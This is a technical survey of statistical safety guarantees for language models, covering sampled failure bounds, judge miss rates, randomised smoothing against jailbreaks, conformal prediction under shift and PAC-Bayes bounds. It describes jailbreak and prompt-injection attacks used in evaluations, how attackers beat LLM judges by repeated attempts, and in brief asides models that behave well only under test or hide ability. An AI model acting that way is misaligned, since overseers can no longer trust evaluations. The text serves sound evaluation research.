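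Suppose k of n independently drawn prompts lead to a harmful answer. The Clopper-Pearson upper bound u is the failure rate at which k or fewer failures would have a chance of only δ:

Σᵢ₌₀ᵏ C(n, i) uⁱ (1 − u)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = δ.

C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the n prompts fail, so each term is the probability of exactly i failures. The bound falls below the true failure rate only when the observed number of failures is so small that, at the true rate, the chance of seeing that many or fewer is below δ. With δ = 5%, this happens in at most 5% of repeated samples. Because the formula uses exact probabilities, it stays reliable when failures are rare, unlike the common bell-curve approximation.

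If no prompt fails, only the term for i = 0 remains, which gives the general rule behind the earlier bound from 3,000 clean prompts:

(1 − u)ⁿ = δ, so u = 1 − δ^(1/n) ≈ ln(1/δ)/n.

For 95% confidence, ln(1/0.05) is almost exactly 3, so the bound is about 3/n. If 1,000 trials produce no failures, the bound is 0.3%, which still allows about 3,000 harmful answers in a million uses. A bound of one in a million takes about three million trials without a failure, or about 4.7 million with a single failure. Some teams report a two-sided interval, which also has a lower limit and divides the 5% between its two ends. After 1,000 trials without a failure, that interval runs from zero to 0.37%.

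### Lumos and the source of prompts

A bound of this kind applies only to the source of the prompts, so someone has to define that source precisely enough to draw from it. *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) presents a programming language for defining such sources. A Lumos program starts from a graph, a set of items with links between related ones. In one example, taken from earlier work on long conversations, the items are questions about dangerous subjects and the links join questions with similar meanings. The program picks a question at random, moves to a linked one and then to another it has not used. It puts the three questions to the model in a single conversation, which passes only if another language model judges each answer safe. After n conversations, the Clopper-Pearson formula bounds the share that fail.

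The language makes such definitions easy to change. In a variant of the program, the next question depends on the model's last answer. The program moves to a question further from its harmful target if the model refused, and to a closer one if the model complied. This imitates a patient questioner better than a random walk does.

Chaudhary and colleagues tested two models that answer questions about pictures, Llava-1.5-7B and Qwen2-VL-7B, on images from a driving simulator. They used 200 samples for each combination of question and weather. The table gives 95% confidence intervals for the share of correct answers.

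| Question | Correct answer | Model | Clear noon | Heavy rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is a right turn possible? | Always yes | Llava | 89–96% | 50–62% |
| | | Qwen2-VL | 78–88% | 3–10% |
| Must the vehicle stop here? | Yes if there is a barrier | Llava | 19–30% | 58–71% |
| | | Qwen2-VL | 49–61% | 79–90% |
| Does a building block the route? | Always no | Llava | 58–73% | 48–63% |
| | | Qwen2-VL | 76–88% | 81–91% |

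The researchers call Qwen2-VL's result for right turns in the rain a critical safety failure, but in the example they print, the model was too cautious, advising against the turn because visibility was poor. Llava's braking result in clear weather looks more dangerous, because in one case Llava said the road was clear when a barrier was just ahead. The right-turn question also has a weakness similar to CoinRun's, since a model could get a perfect score by answering yes to every picture.

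A second experiment shows how much the bounds depend on what counts as a failure. The team asked two small language models to complete private email addresses from the Enron archive, a public collection of a bankrupt company's emails. Each request followed a random mixture of jailbreak instructions, written to get past a model's safeguards. For each of 50 prompts, a tool called Beaver calculated lower and upper limits on the probability of a leak, counting every answer the model could generate. Averaged over ten such tests, the leak rate was between 24% and 48% for Qwen-3 4B and between 10% and 61% for Llama 3.2 3B. When the researchers instead drew one answer per prompt at the models' default settings, the interval was 1% to 6% for both. Both calculations may be correct, because the default settings make unlikely answers even rarer. Anyone who quotes such a bound therefore has to state the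 settings as well as the prompts.

### Rare harmful answers to a single prompt

A language model normally picks each token at random, according to probabilities it calculates, so it may refuse a request a million times and then comply. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) bounds the probability of a harmful answer to one fixed prompt. Sampling gives an upper bound, but its lower bound stays at zero until a harmful answer turns up. The team wanted a lower bound above zero even for harmful answers too rare to find by sampling.

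The possible answers form a tree in which each branch adds a token, and the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities along its path. If a search finds some harmful answers, the sum of their probabilities is a lower bound on the true probability of harm, because any harmful answers it missed would only add to the total. Harm is defined here so that no continuation can undo it, so the search can stop once a partial answer is harmful and count the probability of all its continuations at once.

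To find harmful branches quickly, Nazeri and colleagues collected 64 harmful and 64 harmless answers to the prompt and calculated the average difference between the model's internal activations on the two sets. The search prioritizes branches that are fairly likely and whose activations point in the harmful direction. If this guidance is poor, the search finds little, but the lower bound is still true. The bound needs no confidence level because the probabilities come directly from the model. The methods that Wu and Hilton compared estimate rare probabilities without such a guarantee.

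The search and ordinary sampling were each limited to about 1,000 generated tokens. The table gives the highest lower bound for each prompt across several settings, with the 95% sampling interval at the same setting.

| Subject of the prompt | Model | Lower bound from search | Sampling interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ingredients of an explosive, for a bomb | Llama 3.2 3B | 6.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 0–4.9% |
| Ingredients of an explosive, for peaceful use | Phi-4 | 3.1 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 0–28% |
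| Software for breaking into a neighbour's Wi-Fi | Llama 3.2 3B | 4.3 × 10⁻⁸ | 0–9.2% |
| Ways to rob a bank | Llama 3.2 3B | 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 0–10% |

If the bomb prompt produced failures at the rate of the lower bound, 6.0 × 10⁻⁷, sampling would need about five million answers for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. The budget allowed only about 70. The true rate could still be anywhere between that lower bound and the upper bound of 4.9%, which is about 80,000 times higher. A lower bound above zero can also be too small to matter in practice. At one setting, the bound for Phi-4 was 3.6 × 10⁻³⁴. At that rate, a model giving a billion answers a second would produce one harmful answer in about 10¹⁷ years.

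The method can show that a model is unsafe but cannot show that it is safe. The harmful answers it finds may be its most useful product, since developers can use them in training. In one case, the search found that an odd opening token, "IAA", which the model rarely produces, leads to a harmful answer.

### When the judge is wrong

All these bounds apply to how often a judge labels an answer as harmful. For three of the four prompts, Nazeri and colleagues used a list of three forbidden terms as the judge. One flagged answer lists nitroglycerin, under another name, as an ingredient of nitroglycerin. A word list would also flag a warning that mentions a forbidden term, and it would miss instructions that avoid all three.

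A little algebra shows the effect of such errors. Let r be the share of answers that are really harmful, m the share of harmful answers that the judge misses, and a the share of harmless answers that it wrongly flags. The share that it flags is

s = (1 − m)r + a(1 − r), so r ≤ s/(1 − m).

If the judge flags none of 1,000 answers, the rate s at which it flags answers is at most 0.3%, with 95% confidence. If the judge misses half of all harmful answers, the bound on r, the rate of harmful answers, is twice as high, at 0.6%.

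Miss rates of this size are realistic. *Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails* (Jawad, Landeau and colleagues, 2026) reports them for language models that decide whether to block or allow a text. Given simple instructions, GPT-5.4-mini missed 52% of answers that disclosed private information and 38% of the attacks in a benchmark of prompt injections, which are commands hidden in text that a model has to read. Four purpose-built filters missed between 13% and 94% of the same injections. Correcting for a judge's miss rate of 94% would raise a bound of 0.3% to 5%.

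Jawad and colleagues also showed how to certify a judge. They had a model write different instructions for the judge, counted how many labelled attacks the judge missed under each, and kept only instructions whose Clopper-Pearson upper bound on the miss rate was below a target. With a target of 30% and 90% confidence, they found instructions for the privacy task under which the judge missed 15% to 22% of harmful answers in a fresh test. If such a judge flags none of 1,000 answers from a chatbot, the rate of flagged answers is at most about 0.3% with 95% confidence. The judge is certified to catch at least 70% of harmful answers, so the rate of harmful answers is at most 0.3%/0.7, or about 0.43%. Confidence in this result falls to 85%, because the bound on the flag rate may fail 5% of the time and the bound on the judge 10% of the time.

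Stricter judges raise more false alarms. In one comparison, GPT-4o-mini let through 58% of harmless texts when its instructions met a 10% target for missed injections, and 86% when they met a 30% target. False alarms also raise the bound. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of answers and none are harmful, a sample of 1,000 will produce about ten flags and a bound of about 1.7%. People can read the flagged answers and discard the mistakes, but they would have to read the other 990 to find any harmful answers the judge missed.

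The correction for misses also assumes that the judge misses the chatbot's harmful answers as often as it missed the labelled ones. This assumption may fail if developers train the chatbot against the same judge, since training will tend to remove the harmful answers that the judge catches and leave the rest. If the judge would miss every harmful answer that remains, m is 1 and the sample gives no bound.

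### Draws that are not independent

A thousand prompts can provide much less information than a thousand independent trials. Suppose evaluators write 50 questions and have a model reword each one 20 times. If the chatbot always treats the 20 versions of a question alike, the evaluators have only 50 independent trials. Finding no harmful answers then gives an upper bound of 5.8% on the rate of harmful answers, instead of 0.3%.

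Lumos prevents some of these mistakes by running each draw separately from the same starting point. Chaudhary and colleagues also require that judges and other tools keep no memory between draws and do not change during the test. For example, a judge that is a language model has to start a new session for each draw. But the program cannot detect whether a company silently updates the model behind the judge partway through.

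Developers can also break independence by reusing a sample. If they find three failures, retrain the model and test it again on the same 1,000 prompts, a clean result may show only that those failures were fixed, so they need a new sample for a valid bound. Choosing the best of many versions causes a similar problem, since one of them may pass by luck. Jawad and colleagues allow for this by dividing the permitted error among the candidates. With 20 candidates and 95% confidence overall, each is allowed a 0.25% chance of error, and 1,000 clean trials then give a bound of 0.6% instead of 0.3%.

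### Prompts in use, and prompts that attackers choose

The remaining assumption, that the sampled prompts resemble those in use, is the hardest to secure. Let D(x) be the probability of prompt x in the sample's source, D′(x) its probability in use and f(x) the chance that the model fails on it. If no prompt is more than w times as likely in use as in the source, then

failure rate in use = Σ D′(x)f(x) ≤ w Σ D(x)f(x) ≤ wε,

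where ε is the sampled bound. If Swahili prompts make up 0.1% of the source but 5% of real use, w is at least 50, and a bound of 0.3% grows to at least 15%. Evaluators who know how use has changed can sample again in the right proportions, which gives a much better bound than multiplying by w.

An attacker makes w very large. If the source contains 10,000 equally likely prompts and the attacker always sends the same one, w is 10,000 and the bound is vacuous. If the attacker's prompt isn't in the source, no value of w is large enough.

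Putting attacks into the source helps only to a limited extent, because the bounds on email leaks describe an attacker who picks jailbreak instructions at random, whereas a real attacker keeps whatever works. Suppose 1% of the possible instructions always succeed. Someone who tries 100 at random has a 63% chance of finding at least one of these, and can then reuse and share it. Human testers search for failures in much the same way.

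Jawad and colleagues tried repeated attacks on their judges, counting an attack as successful if any of up to N attempts got through. Two sets of instructions that other methods had optimised for average performance missed 33% and 37% of injections in the ordinary test, and both miss rates reached 80% within 100 attempts. The instructions certified at a 10% target missed no more than 7% after 100 attempts. This test result is encouraging, but the researchers say their guarantee does not cover attackers who try repeatedly, or changes in the mix of attacks, the users or the judge model.

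A model that behaves well only when tested would have a similar effect, since even three million sampled answers with none harmful would bound only how often it gives harmful answers in tests.

### Randomised smoothing

One way to get a guarantee against an attacker is to let the defender supply the randomness. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter developed this idea, randomised smoothing, for image classifiers in 2019. The defender makes many copies of an image, adds random noise from a bell curve with standard deviation σ to every pixel value, classifies each copy and takes a majority vote. If the winning answer has a probability p above one half on noisy copies, no change to the image smaller than

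R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

can alter the vote. The size of a change is its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values. Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard bell curve, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) ≈ 1.28 means that 90% of the curve lies below 1.28 standard deviations. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, the radius R is about 0.64.

The formula comes from the worst classifier that is consistent with p. This classifier gives the winning answer on one side of a flat boundary and a wrong answer on the other. For 90% of the noisy copies to fall on the right side, the boundary must be 1.28σ from the image. An attacker who moves the image a distance d straight towards it leaves a share

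Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ)

on the right side. The share falls to one half when d = 1.28σ = 0.64. Any other classifier with the same p does at least as well, so the defender doesn't have to analyse the network.

The defender still estimates p from a sample, using a Clopper-Pearson lower bound. But now the draws are noise that the defender generates, so they are independent by construction. The guarantee holds for every choice of prompt or image within the radius, so nobody has to guess which one the attacker will choose. The radius is small, however. If an attacker spreads a change of length 0.64 evenly over a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels with values from 0 to 1, each value moves by less than half of one of the usual 255 brightness steps.

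Text needs a different kind of noise, so Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, hide each token of a prompt with probability β, or replace it with a random one. A second model repairs the damaged text, and a language model acting as a detector labels the result safe or unsafe. The certificate therefore applies to the detector, and a chatbot behind it could still give a harmful answer to a prompt the detector allows.

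If an attacker replaces d tokens, the noise hides all of them with probability βᵈ, and the noisy copies then look exactly as they would have without the attack. In the worst case, the detector is wrong on all other copies. If it flags a share p of the copies of the original prompt, it must flag at least

p − (1 − βᵈ)

of the copies of the altered one. With β = 0.1 and p = 0.995, this guarantees 9.5% after one replacement, 0.5% after two and nothing after three.

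A majority vote is impossible with such numbers, so Chen and colleagues count a prompt as harmful if the detector flags more than 46 in a million of its noisy copies. When they raised this threshold to 1%, the average certified radius in one set of tests fell from 1.64 tokens to 0.89, and at 10% it was zero. They chose the low threshold by trying harmless prompts and say that this does not establish the rate of false alarms. Using the threshold would also take a lot of computation. By the 3/n rule, the detector would need about 65,000 noisy copies of each harmless prompt to show that the share it flags is below the threshold.

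On 50 short harmful requests, the average certified radius was 2.02 tokens with GPT-4o as the detector and about one token with the older Vicuna-7B. Llama-3-8B reached a certified radius of 6.41 replaced tokens in a setting designed for attacks near the end of a prompt, which left the first ten tokens free of noise and added padding after the request. The certificates used a million noisy copies per request, and the whole set took about two weeks on eight graphics processors. By comparison, erase-and-check needs only 21 runs of its classifier to cover 20 tokens added at the end of a request.

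Sampling is again needed to estimate how well the detector handles requests unlike those 50. The guarantee also does not cover inserted or deleted tokens.

Better mathematics would not enlarge the radius much for short requests. Chen and colleagues marked the tokens that carry each request's harmful meaning and found that replacing about three of them, on average, was enough to make the request harmless. A detector that still flagged the request after those changes would be wrong. An attacker can also reword a request completely without changing its meaning, so the number of changed tokens is a poor measure of how much two requests differ in meaning.

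## Conformal prediction when a language model's settings change

A bound on a chatbot's overall failure rate doesn't help users decide which answers to doubt. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues pioneered in the 1990s, returns a set of possible answers to each question instead of a single one. The user chooses in advance how often the set should contain the right answer (the coverage), for example 90% of the time. The method works with any model and any distribution of questions, but it requires exchangeable data, and a change in a language model's settings is enough to violate this requirement.

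### From 99 scores to a guarantee

Suppose a language model gives a probability to each option of a multiple-choice question, and a developer wants 90% coverage. The permitted error rate α is then 0.1. In split conformal prediction, a simple version of the method, the developer takes four steps:

1. Set aside n questions with known answers that played no part in training the model. Here n is 99.
2. Give each question a score, equal to 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right answer. A high score means that the model did badly.
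3. Sort the scores and take the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest as the threshold q, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. Here ⌈100 × 0.9⌉ = 90, so q is the 90th smallest of the 99 scores.
4. For a new question, score every option as if it were the right answer, and return all the options that score at most q.

If q is 0.85, the set contains every option that the model gives a probability of at least 15%. The first three steps make up the calibration.

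The proof of coverage is short. Let S₁, …, S₉₉ be the calibration scores and S₁₀₀ the score of the right answer to the new question. The set contains the right answer exactly when S₁₀₀ is at most q. If no two scores are equal, this happens exactly when S₁₀₀ is among the 90 smallest of all 100 scores. Because the 100 questions are exchangeable, S₁₀₀ is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so

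P(S₁₀₀ ≤ q) = 90/100 = 0.9.

Ties can only raise this probability. For other sample sizes, the probability is at least 1 − α, and without ties it exceeds 1 − α by less than 1/(n + 1).

The proof does not depend on how good the model is. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024) point out in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* that the guarantee holds even for an extremely poor model and a small sample. The sets are larger in these cases. With only eight calibration questions, the threshold in step 3 would be the ninth smallest of eight scores, which doesn't exist, so the threshold is infinite and the method returns every option.

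The 90% is also an average over possible calibration samples. With 99 questions, the coverage of the threshold computed from any one sample typically differs from 90% by about three percentage points. A Clopper-Pearson bound, by contrast, limits one system's failure rate with a stated confidence.

### The same questions at another temperature

The scores depend on the questions and on the settings the developer uses to run the model. One setting is numerical precision. Storing each of the model's parameters in 4 or 8 bits instead of 16 saves memory but slightly changes the model's calculations. Another is the temperature T. If the model calculates a raw value ℓ for an option, the option's probability is proportional to exp(ℓ/T), so a lower temperature concentrates probability on the options with the highest raw values.

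Suppose a question has two options, and at T = 1 the right one is a sixteenth as likely as the wrong one. At T = 2 the right option is a quarter as likely, so its probability is 20%. At T = 0.5 it is 1/256 as likely, so its probability is 0.4%. A developer who calibrates at T = 2 and gets a threshold of 0.85 will accept options with a probability of at least 15%. The prediction set will then include the right answer at T = 2 but exclude it at T = 0.5, although the model ranks the two options in the same order at both temperatures.

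Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026), in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, measured how much this matters. They tested eight small language models, with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, on four benchmarks. Each model ran at 12 settings, combining three levels of precision with four temperatures from 0.5 to 2. The target coverage was 0.90 throughout. The table gives the coverage, averaged over the eight models, on new questions answered at 4-bit precision and a temperature of 0.5. The "Matched" column gives the result when calibration used those same settings. The other columns give the average over the 11 other calibration settings and the result for each model's worst one.

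| Benchmark | Matched | Mismatched, average | Mismatched, worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (hard questions with up to ten options) | 0.902 | 0.639 | 0.508 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday questions with five options) | 0.912 | 0.827 | 0.789 |
| DBPedia-14 (sorting texts into 14 categories) | 0.901 | 0.863 | 0.827 |
| MobileActions (choosing a function on a phone) | 0.901 | 0.897 | 0.882 |

With mismatched settings, the sets missed the right answer on MMLU-Pro more than a third of the time on average, instead of a tenth. The lowest coverage for a single model was 0.443. The distribution of questions and the trained weights had not changed. The sets were too small, averaging four options compared with about seven when the settings matched. Even the matched sets were not very informative, since they contained most of the options.

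The effect of mismatched calibration was hard to predict. On DBPedia-14, it lowered average coverage from 0.900 to 0.795 for Qwen2.5-3B but raised it from 0.908 to 0.946 for the larger Qwen2.5-7B. Doula and Mühlhäuser conclude that a change in either temperature or precision is enough to cause failures. Their averages do not clearly separate the two, because nine of the 11 mismatched calibrations in the table used a different temperature, and most of those nine also used a different precision.

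The theorem guarantees coverage only when the scores are exchangeable, so these results are consistent with it. But evaluators usually calibrate and test a language model with the same settings, so their tests cannot show whether coverage holds under other settings. A company may later reduce the model's numerical precision to save memory, or let users choose the temperature, and still quote the old coverage.

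### Coverage as an average

Even with unchanged settings, 90% coverage does not mean 90% for every kind of question. Suppose 90% of questions are easy, with a coverage of 0.95, and 10% are hard, with a coverage of 0.45. The total is

0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.45 = 0.90.

If half the questions in use are hard, the total falls to

0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.45 = 0.70,

although the coverage of each kind is the same as before. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, give a medical example. A doctor's predictions could have 95% coverage over all patients and still be wrong for every patient under 25, if they were right often enough for older ones. A patient would prefer conditional coverage, a guarantee that applies to people with exactly that patient's age, history and symptoms.

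No method can usefully guarantee 90% coverage for each individual question under every possible distribution of data. The argument, as Angelopoulos and colleagues present it, starts with any question x and any answer y, however absurd. A second distribution matches the real one, except that a tiny share ε of its draws are x with y as the right answer. Under this second distribution, a method with the guarantee must include y in its set for x at least 90% of the time. But a sample of n questions contains one of these added draws with probability at most nε, so the method can hardly ever distinguish the two distributions. Under the real distribution, it must therefore also include y with probability at least 0.9 − nε. Since ε can be arbitrarily small, that probability is at least 0.9.

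The same holds for every answer, so the sets for a question with ten options must contain at least nine options on average. A method that ignored all data and returned all ten options 90% of the time, and none otherwise, would do just as well. If the answer is a number, such as a change in blood pressure, the range of predictions must be infinitely wide at least 90% of the time. The theorem assumes that exactly the same input practically never recurs, which is nearly true of long prompts to a chatbot.

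A weaker aim is to guarantee coverage within every large enough group. Suppose a doctor wants 95% coverage within any group that makes up at least 10% of patients. Predictions with 99.5% coverage overall would achieve this, because even if all the misses fell in one group of that size, they would affect at most 5% of it. But these predictions would be very wide, and Barber and colleagues proved that essentially no method can do better.

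Naming a limited number of groups in advance and calibrating each one separately does work. For 90% coverage, each group needs at least nine calibration examples to get a finite threshold, and many more to get a stable one. If easy and hard questions each have 0.90 coverage, overall coverage is 0.90 for any mixture of the two. Separate calibration therefore also protects against changes in the mixture, but only for groups that someone has named in advance and can recognise in a new question.

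### Repairs and what they assume

If nobody can divide the inputs into groups but the developer knows how their distribution has changed, weighting can restore the coverage. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) weights each calibration score by the density ratio, which is the likelihood of its input in use divided by its likelihood in the calibration data. The threshold is the lowest score at which the scores up to and including it carry at least 90% of the total weight. That total includes the weight of the new input, whose score the method treats as infinite to be safe. When the share of hard questions rises from 10% to 50%, each hard question gets a weight of 5 and each easy one about 0.56.

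The proof requires the density ratio to be known. It also requires each input to have the same distribution of right answers as before, so it doesn't cover concept shift. The researchers tested the method on 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wing sections, creating the shift themselves so that they knew the ratio. Ordinary conformal prediction had an average coverage of 90.2% without the shift and 82.2% with it. Weighting raised average coverage under the shift to 90.8%. Coverage varied more from trial to trial with weighting, because unequal weights reduce the effective sample size, commonly estimated as (Σw)²/Σw². In the example with hard and easy questions, 1,000 calibration questions would have an effective sample size of about 360.

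For a language model, nobody knows the density ratio between old and new prompts. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, estimate it by turning each prompt into a list of 384 numbers that represent its meaning and training a classifier to distinguish old prompts from new ones. They also replace the new prompt's own weight with the largest weight in the calibration data, because the original weight can be so large that the method might often return every possible answer.

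They calibrated 16 models on questions from one subject and tested them on another, for all 272 ordered pairs of 17 subjects. For several models, ordinary conformal prediction fell short of 90% coverage on more than half of the pairs. The new method raised every model's median coverage while making the prediction sets only modestly larger, although some pairs still fell short. It needs a batch of prompts from the new subject, but not their answers. Its guarantee allows coverage to fall below the target by an amount that depends on how differently the model's scores behave in the two subjects, and measuring that difference would require the answers.

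Neither kind of weighting would have helped on MMLU-Pro when the temperature changed. The questions still came from the same distribution, so every weight would be 1 and the threshold would not change.

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, make no assumption about the type of shift. They prove that

loss of coverage ≤ Σ wᵢdᵢ / (1 + Σ wᵢ).

Here wᵢ is a weight between 0 and 1 that the developer fixes in advance for calibration example i. The distance dᵢ measures how much the distribution of the whole data sequence would change if example i and the new example swapped places. It is a total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. For independent examples, dᵢ is at most twice the distance between the distributions of example i and the new example. If the distance between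 those two distributions is 0.05 for every calibration example, a method with a 90% target still has at least 80% coverage.

When conditions drift gradually, a developer can lower the bound by giving recent examples more weight. On records of Australian electricity use, this kept coverage near 90% through a long period in which the coverage of ordinary conformal prediction fell far below that. But the distances are usually unknown and can be large. In the worst MMLU-Pro case, coverage was 44.3%, so no correct bound could have guaranteed higher coverage.

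A more cautious developer can raise the threshold in advance. *Robust Validation* (Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) sets a limit on the size of the shift and calculates a threshold that works for the worst distribution within that limit. As with sampled failure rates, if no input becomes more than five times as likely, misses can become at most five times as common, so a threshold set for 98% coverage still gives at least 90%. The paper's method limits a measure of average change instead of the maximum. Because it can be applied to the scores themselves, it could in principle allow for a change of temperature.

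The guarantee fails if the real shift exceeds the limit. Cauchois and colleagues estimate a plausible limit from the variety in existing data, but they call this step heuristic. Some shift is likely even when people try to avoid it. Other researchers followed the original procedures to build new test sets for two standard image benchmarks, and published models lost 3% to 15% of their accuracy on one and more than 11% on the other.

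For temperature and precision, a developer can list the possible settings instead of guessing the size of the shift. Doula and Mühlhäuser calibrated separately for all 12 combinations and used the highest threshold. If the questions are exchangeable, this guarantees the target coverage for each of those combinations, but not for any other. On MMLU-Pro, it restored average coverage to 0.92, with sets of about 7.5 options instead of 7.1. The increase was larger for Gemma-2-2B on DBPedia-14, where the average set grew from 3.5 categories to 6.0. A more elaborate method, which infers the likely settings from the model's output, returned nearly every option on MMLU-Pro for two of the eight models.

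Pooling the calibration data from all 12 combinations worked badly, with a coverage of 0.686 on MMLU-Pro. Pooling is valid only if the settings in use vary in the same proportions as in the pooled data. Recalibrating with the settings in use is a much easier remedy for a developer who knows what they are. For MMLU-Pro, this means running the model on 2,500 questions.

If the right answers become available later, the threshold can follow the shift. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, change the permitted error rate after each prediction:

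αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ).

Here αₜ is the error rate used to set the threshold for prediction t, and errₜ is 1 if the set missed the right answer and 0 if it didn't. With a target α of 0.1 and a step size γ of 0.005, each miss lowers αₜ by 0.0045, which makes the next set larger, and each success raises it by 0.0005. The rate therefore stays level only when there are nine successes for every miss. If αₜ drops below 0, the method returns every possible answer and cannot miss, so αₜ rises again. A similar argument stops it from rising far above 1. Because αₜ can't drift away, the share of misses after T predictions has to approach the target:

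|share of misses − 0.1| ≤ (0.9 + γ)/(Tγ),

if α₁ is 0.1. After 1,000 predictions the bound is 18 percentage points, and after 10,000 it is 1.8.

This holds for any sequence of data, even one that an adversary chooses. In a test on share prices, the method kept coverage close to 90% for the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis, when a fixed error rate failed. It suits such forecasts better than chatbot answers because the true value soon becomes known, whereas nobody checks every answer from a chatbot.

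The guarantee also covers only the long-run average. A forecaster could meet it by returning every possible value nine times out of ten and no value the tenth time. It could also miss repeatedly during a crisis and make up for it with needlessly wide ranges afterwards. Later versions reduce this weakness. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) gives bounds for shorter periods that don't require knowing the size of the shift in advance. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) describes a method that adapts faster by recalculating past errors as new data arrive.

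### Coverage and goals

Coverage supports the behavioural claim that a model combined with a threshold produces sets containing the right answer at a stated rate. It provides very little evidence about what the model is trying to do, because the theorem holds for every model. If a model was trying to mislead its users and always gave the right answer the lowest probability, conformal prediction would still achieve 90% coverage by returning nearly every option.

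The size of the sets is more informative. Small sets with good coverage show that the model's probabilities separate right answers from wrong ones, which is evidence of ability. Large sets may mean that the model lacks the ability or is hiding it. Lin and colleagues warn against treating the larger sets that restore coverage after a shift as evidence that the model itself has become reliable.

Like a sampled bound, the guarantee fails for a model that behaves differently in tests. Doula and Mühlhäuser prove that coverage can fall to zero. In their example, every calibration score is 0, so the threshold is also 0, but every score in deployment is 1. They were considering changes of settings, but the example also fits a model that is certain of the right answer in tests and of a wrong one otherwise.

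Researchers could in theory apply conformal prediction directly to goals, by predicting a set of possible goals for each AI system. They would need a calibration sample of systems whose goals they already knew, and a reason to assume that the new system is exchangeable with them. Small models trained to have particular goals would not justify this assumption for a frontier model whose goals nobody chose.

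## Generalisation bounds for models trained by reinforcement learning

A generalisation bound is an upper limit on how much worse a model will do on new examples than on the ones it learned from. It can use the training data, whereas sampled failure rates and conformal prediction need data not used in training. The evidence is mixed on how well reinforcement learning on language models generalises. Some studies find that its gains are fragile on unseen problems, and others find that it generalises better than ordinary fine-tuning.

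### Probably approximately correct

These bounds come from the theory of probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. "Approximately correct" means that the true error rate is within a stated margin of the observed one. "Probably" means that this holds for at least a share 1 − δ of the training samples that someone might have drawn. The version called PAC-Bayes is

true risk ≤ observed risk + √((KL + ln(2√n/δ)) / 2n).

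Risk is average loss, such as an error rate, and n is the number of independent training examples. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures the information that training added to a prior choice. Before seeing the data, the researcher gives each possible model h a prior probability P(h). Training then produces a distribution Q over models, and

KL = Σ Q(h) ln(Q(h)/P(h)).

If training ends with a single model h, the KL divergence is ln(1/P(h)), where P(h) is the model's prior probability. A model with a prior probability of 2⁻ᵏ takes k bits to specify, and each bit adds ln 2, or about 0.69, to the KL divergence.

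The cost arises because training compares a vast number of models and tends to favour one that was lucky on the sample. For a single model fixed in advance, the chance that its observed error is more than t below its true error is at most exp(−2nt²). Jawad and colleagues dealt with 20 candidate judges by giving each an equal part of the permitted error δ. Here each model gets a part proportional to its prior probability, δP(h). Solving exp(−2nt²) = δP(h) gives a margin of

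t = √((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n).

The parts add up to at most δ, so with confidence 1 − δ the bound holds for every model at once, including the one that training produces. The logarithm in the PAC-Bayes version is slightly larger because that theorem also covers random mixtures of models.

With n = 10,000, an observed error of 5% and δ = 0.05, the logarithm is about 8.3. If KL is 500, the margin is √(508.3/20,000), or 15.9 percentage points, and the bound is about 21%. If KL is 20,000, the margin is 100 points and the bound is 105%, which is vacuous. These KL values correspond to about 90 bytes and 3.6 kilobytes of information, so even a very small file can be too large to give a useful bound. An error of 5% on a fresh test set of 10,000 examples would give a bound of about 6.2%, because the model was fixed before the test and the margin is only √(ln(1/δ)/2n). The Clopper-Pearson formula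 would give about 5.4%.

### Reasons to accept a looser bound

One reason to use a PAC-Bayes bound instead of a held-out test is that labelled data can be scarce, and every example in a test set is one fewer for training. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, by Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026), compares the two methods on four sets of safety data. When the researchers held out very few examples, the PAC-Bayes bound was better on all four, by up to 27 percentage points. But on the two smallest sets, with 792 and 1,344 examples, the ordinary test did better once about 10% were held out, so the bound saves only a modest amount of labelled data in practice.

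The better reason to compute a bound is that it helps explain why a model generalises, whereas a test set only measures how well it does. Large networks can memorise random labels, so older theories, which measured how many patterns a network could fit, gave vacuous bounds for them. A PAC-Bayes bound depends instead on the model that training found. It can be computed for a model trained by any method, using the model's error on the training data and the size of its compressed file, which bounds KL. A network that memorised 10,000 random yes-or-no labels would have to store about 10,000 bits, which gives a margin of 59 points. The margin should be this large, because the network's true error on new random labels is 50%. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that such bounds account for much of what people find puzzling about large networks.

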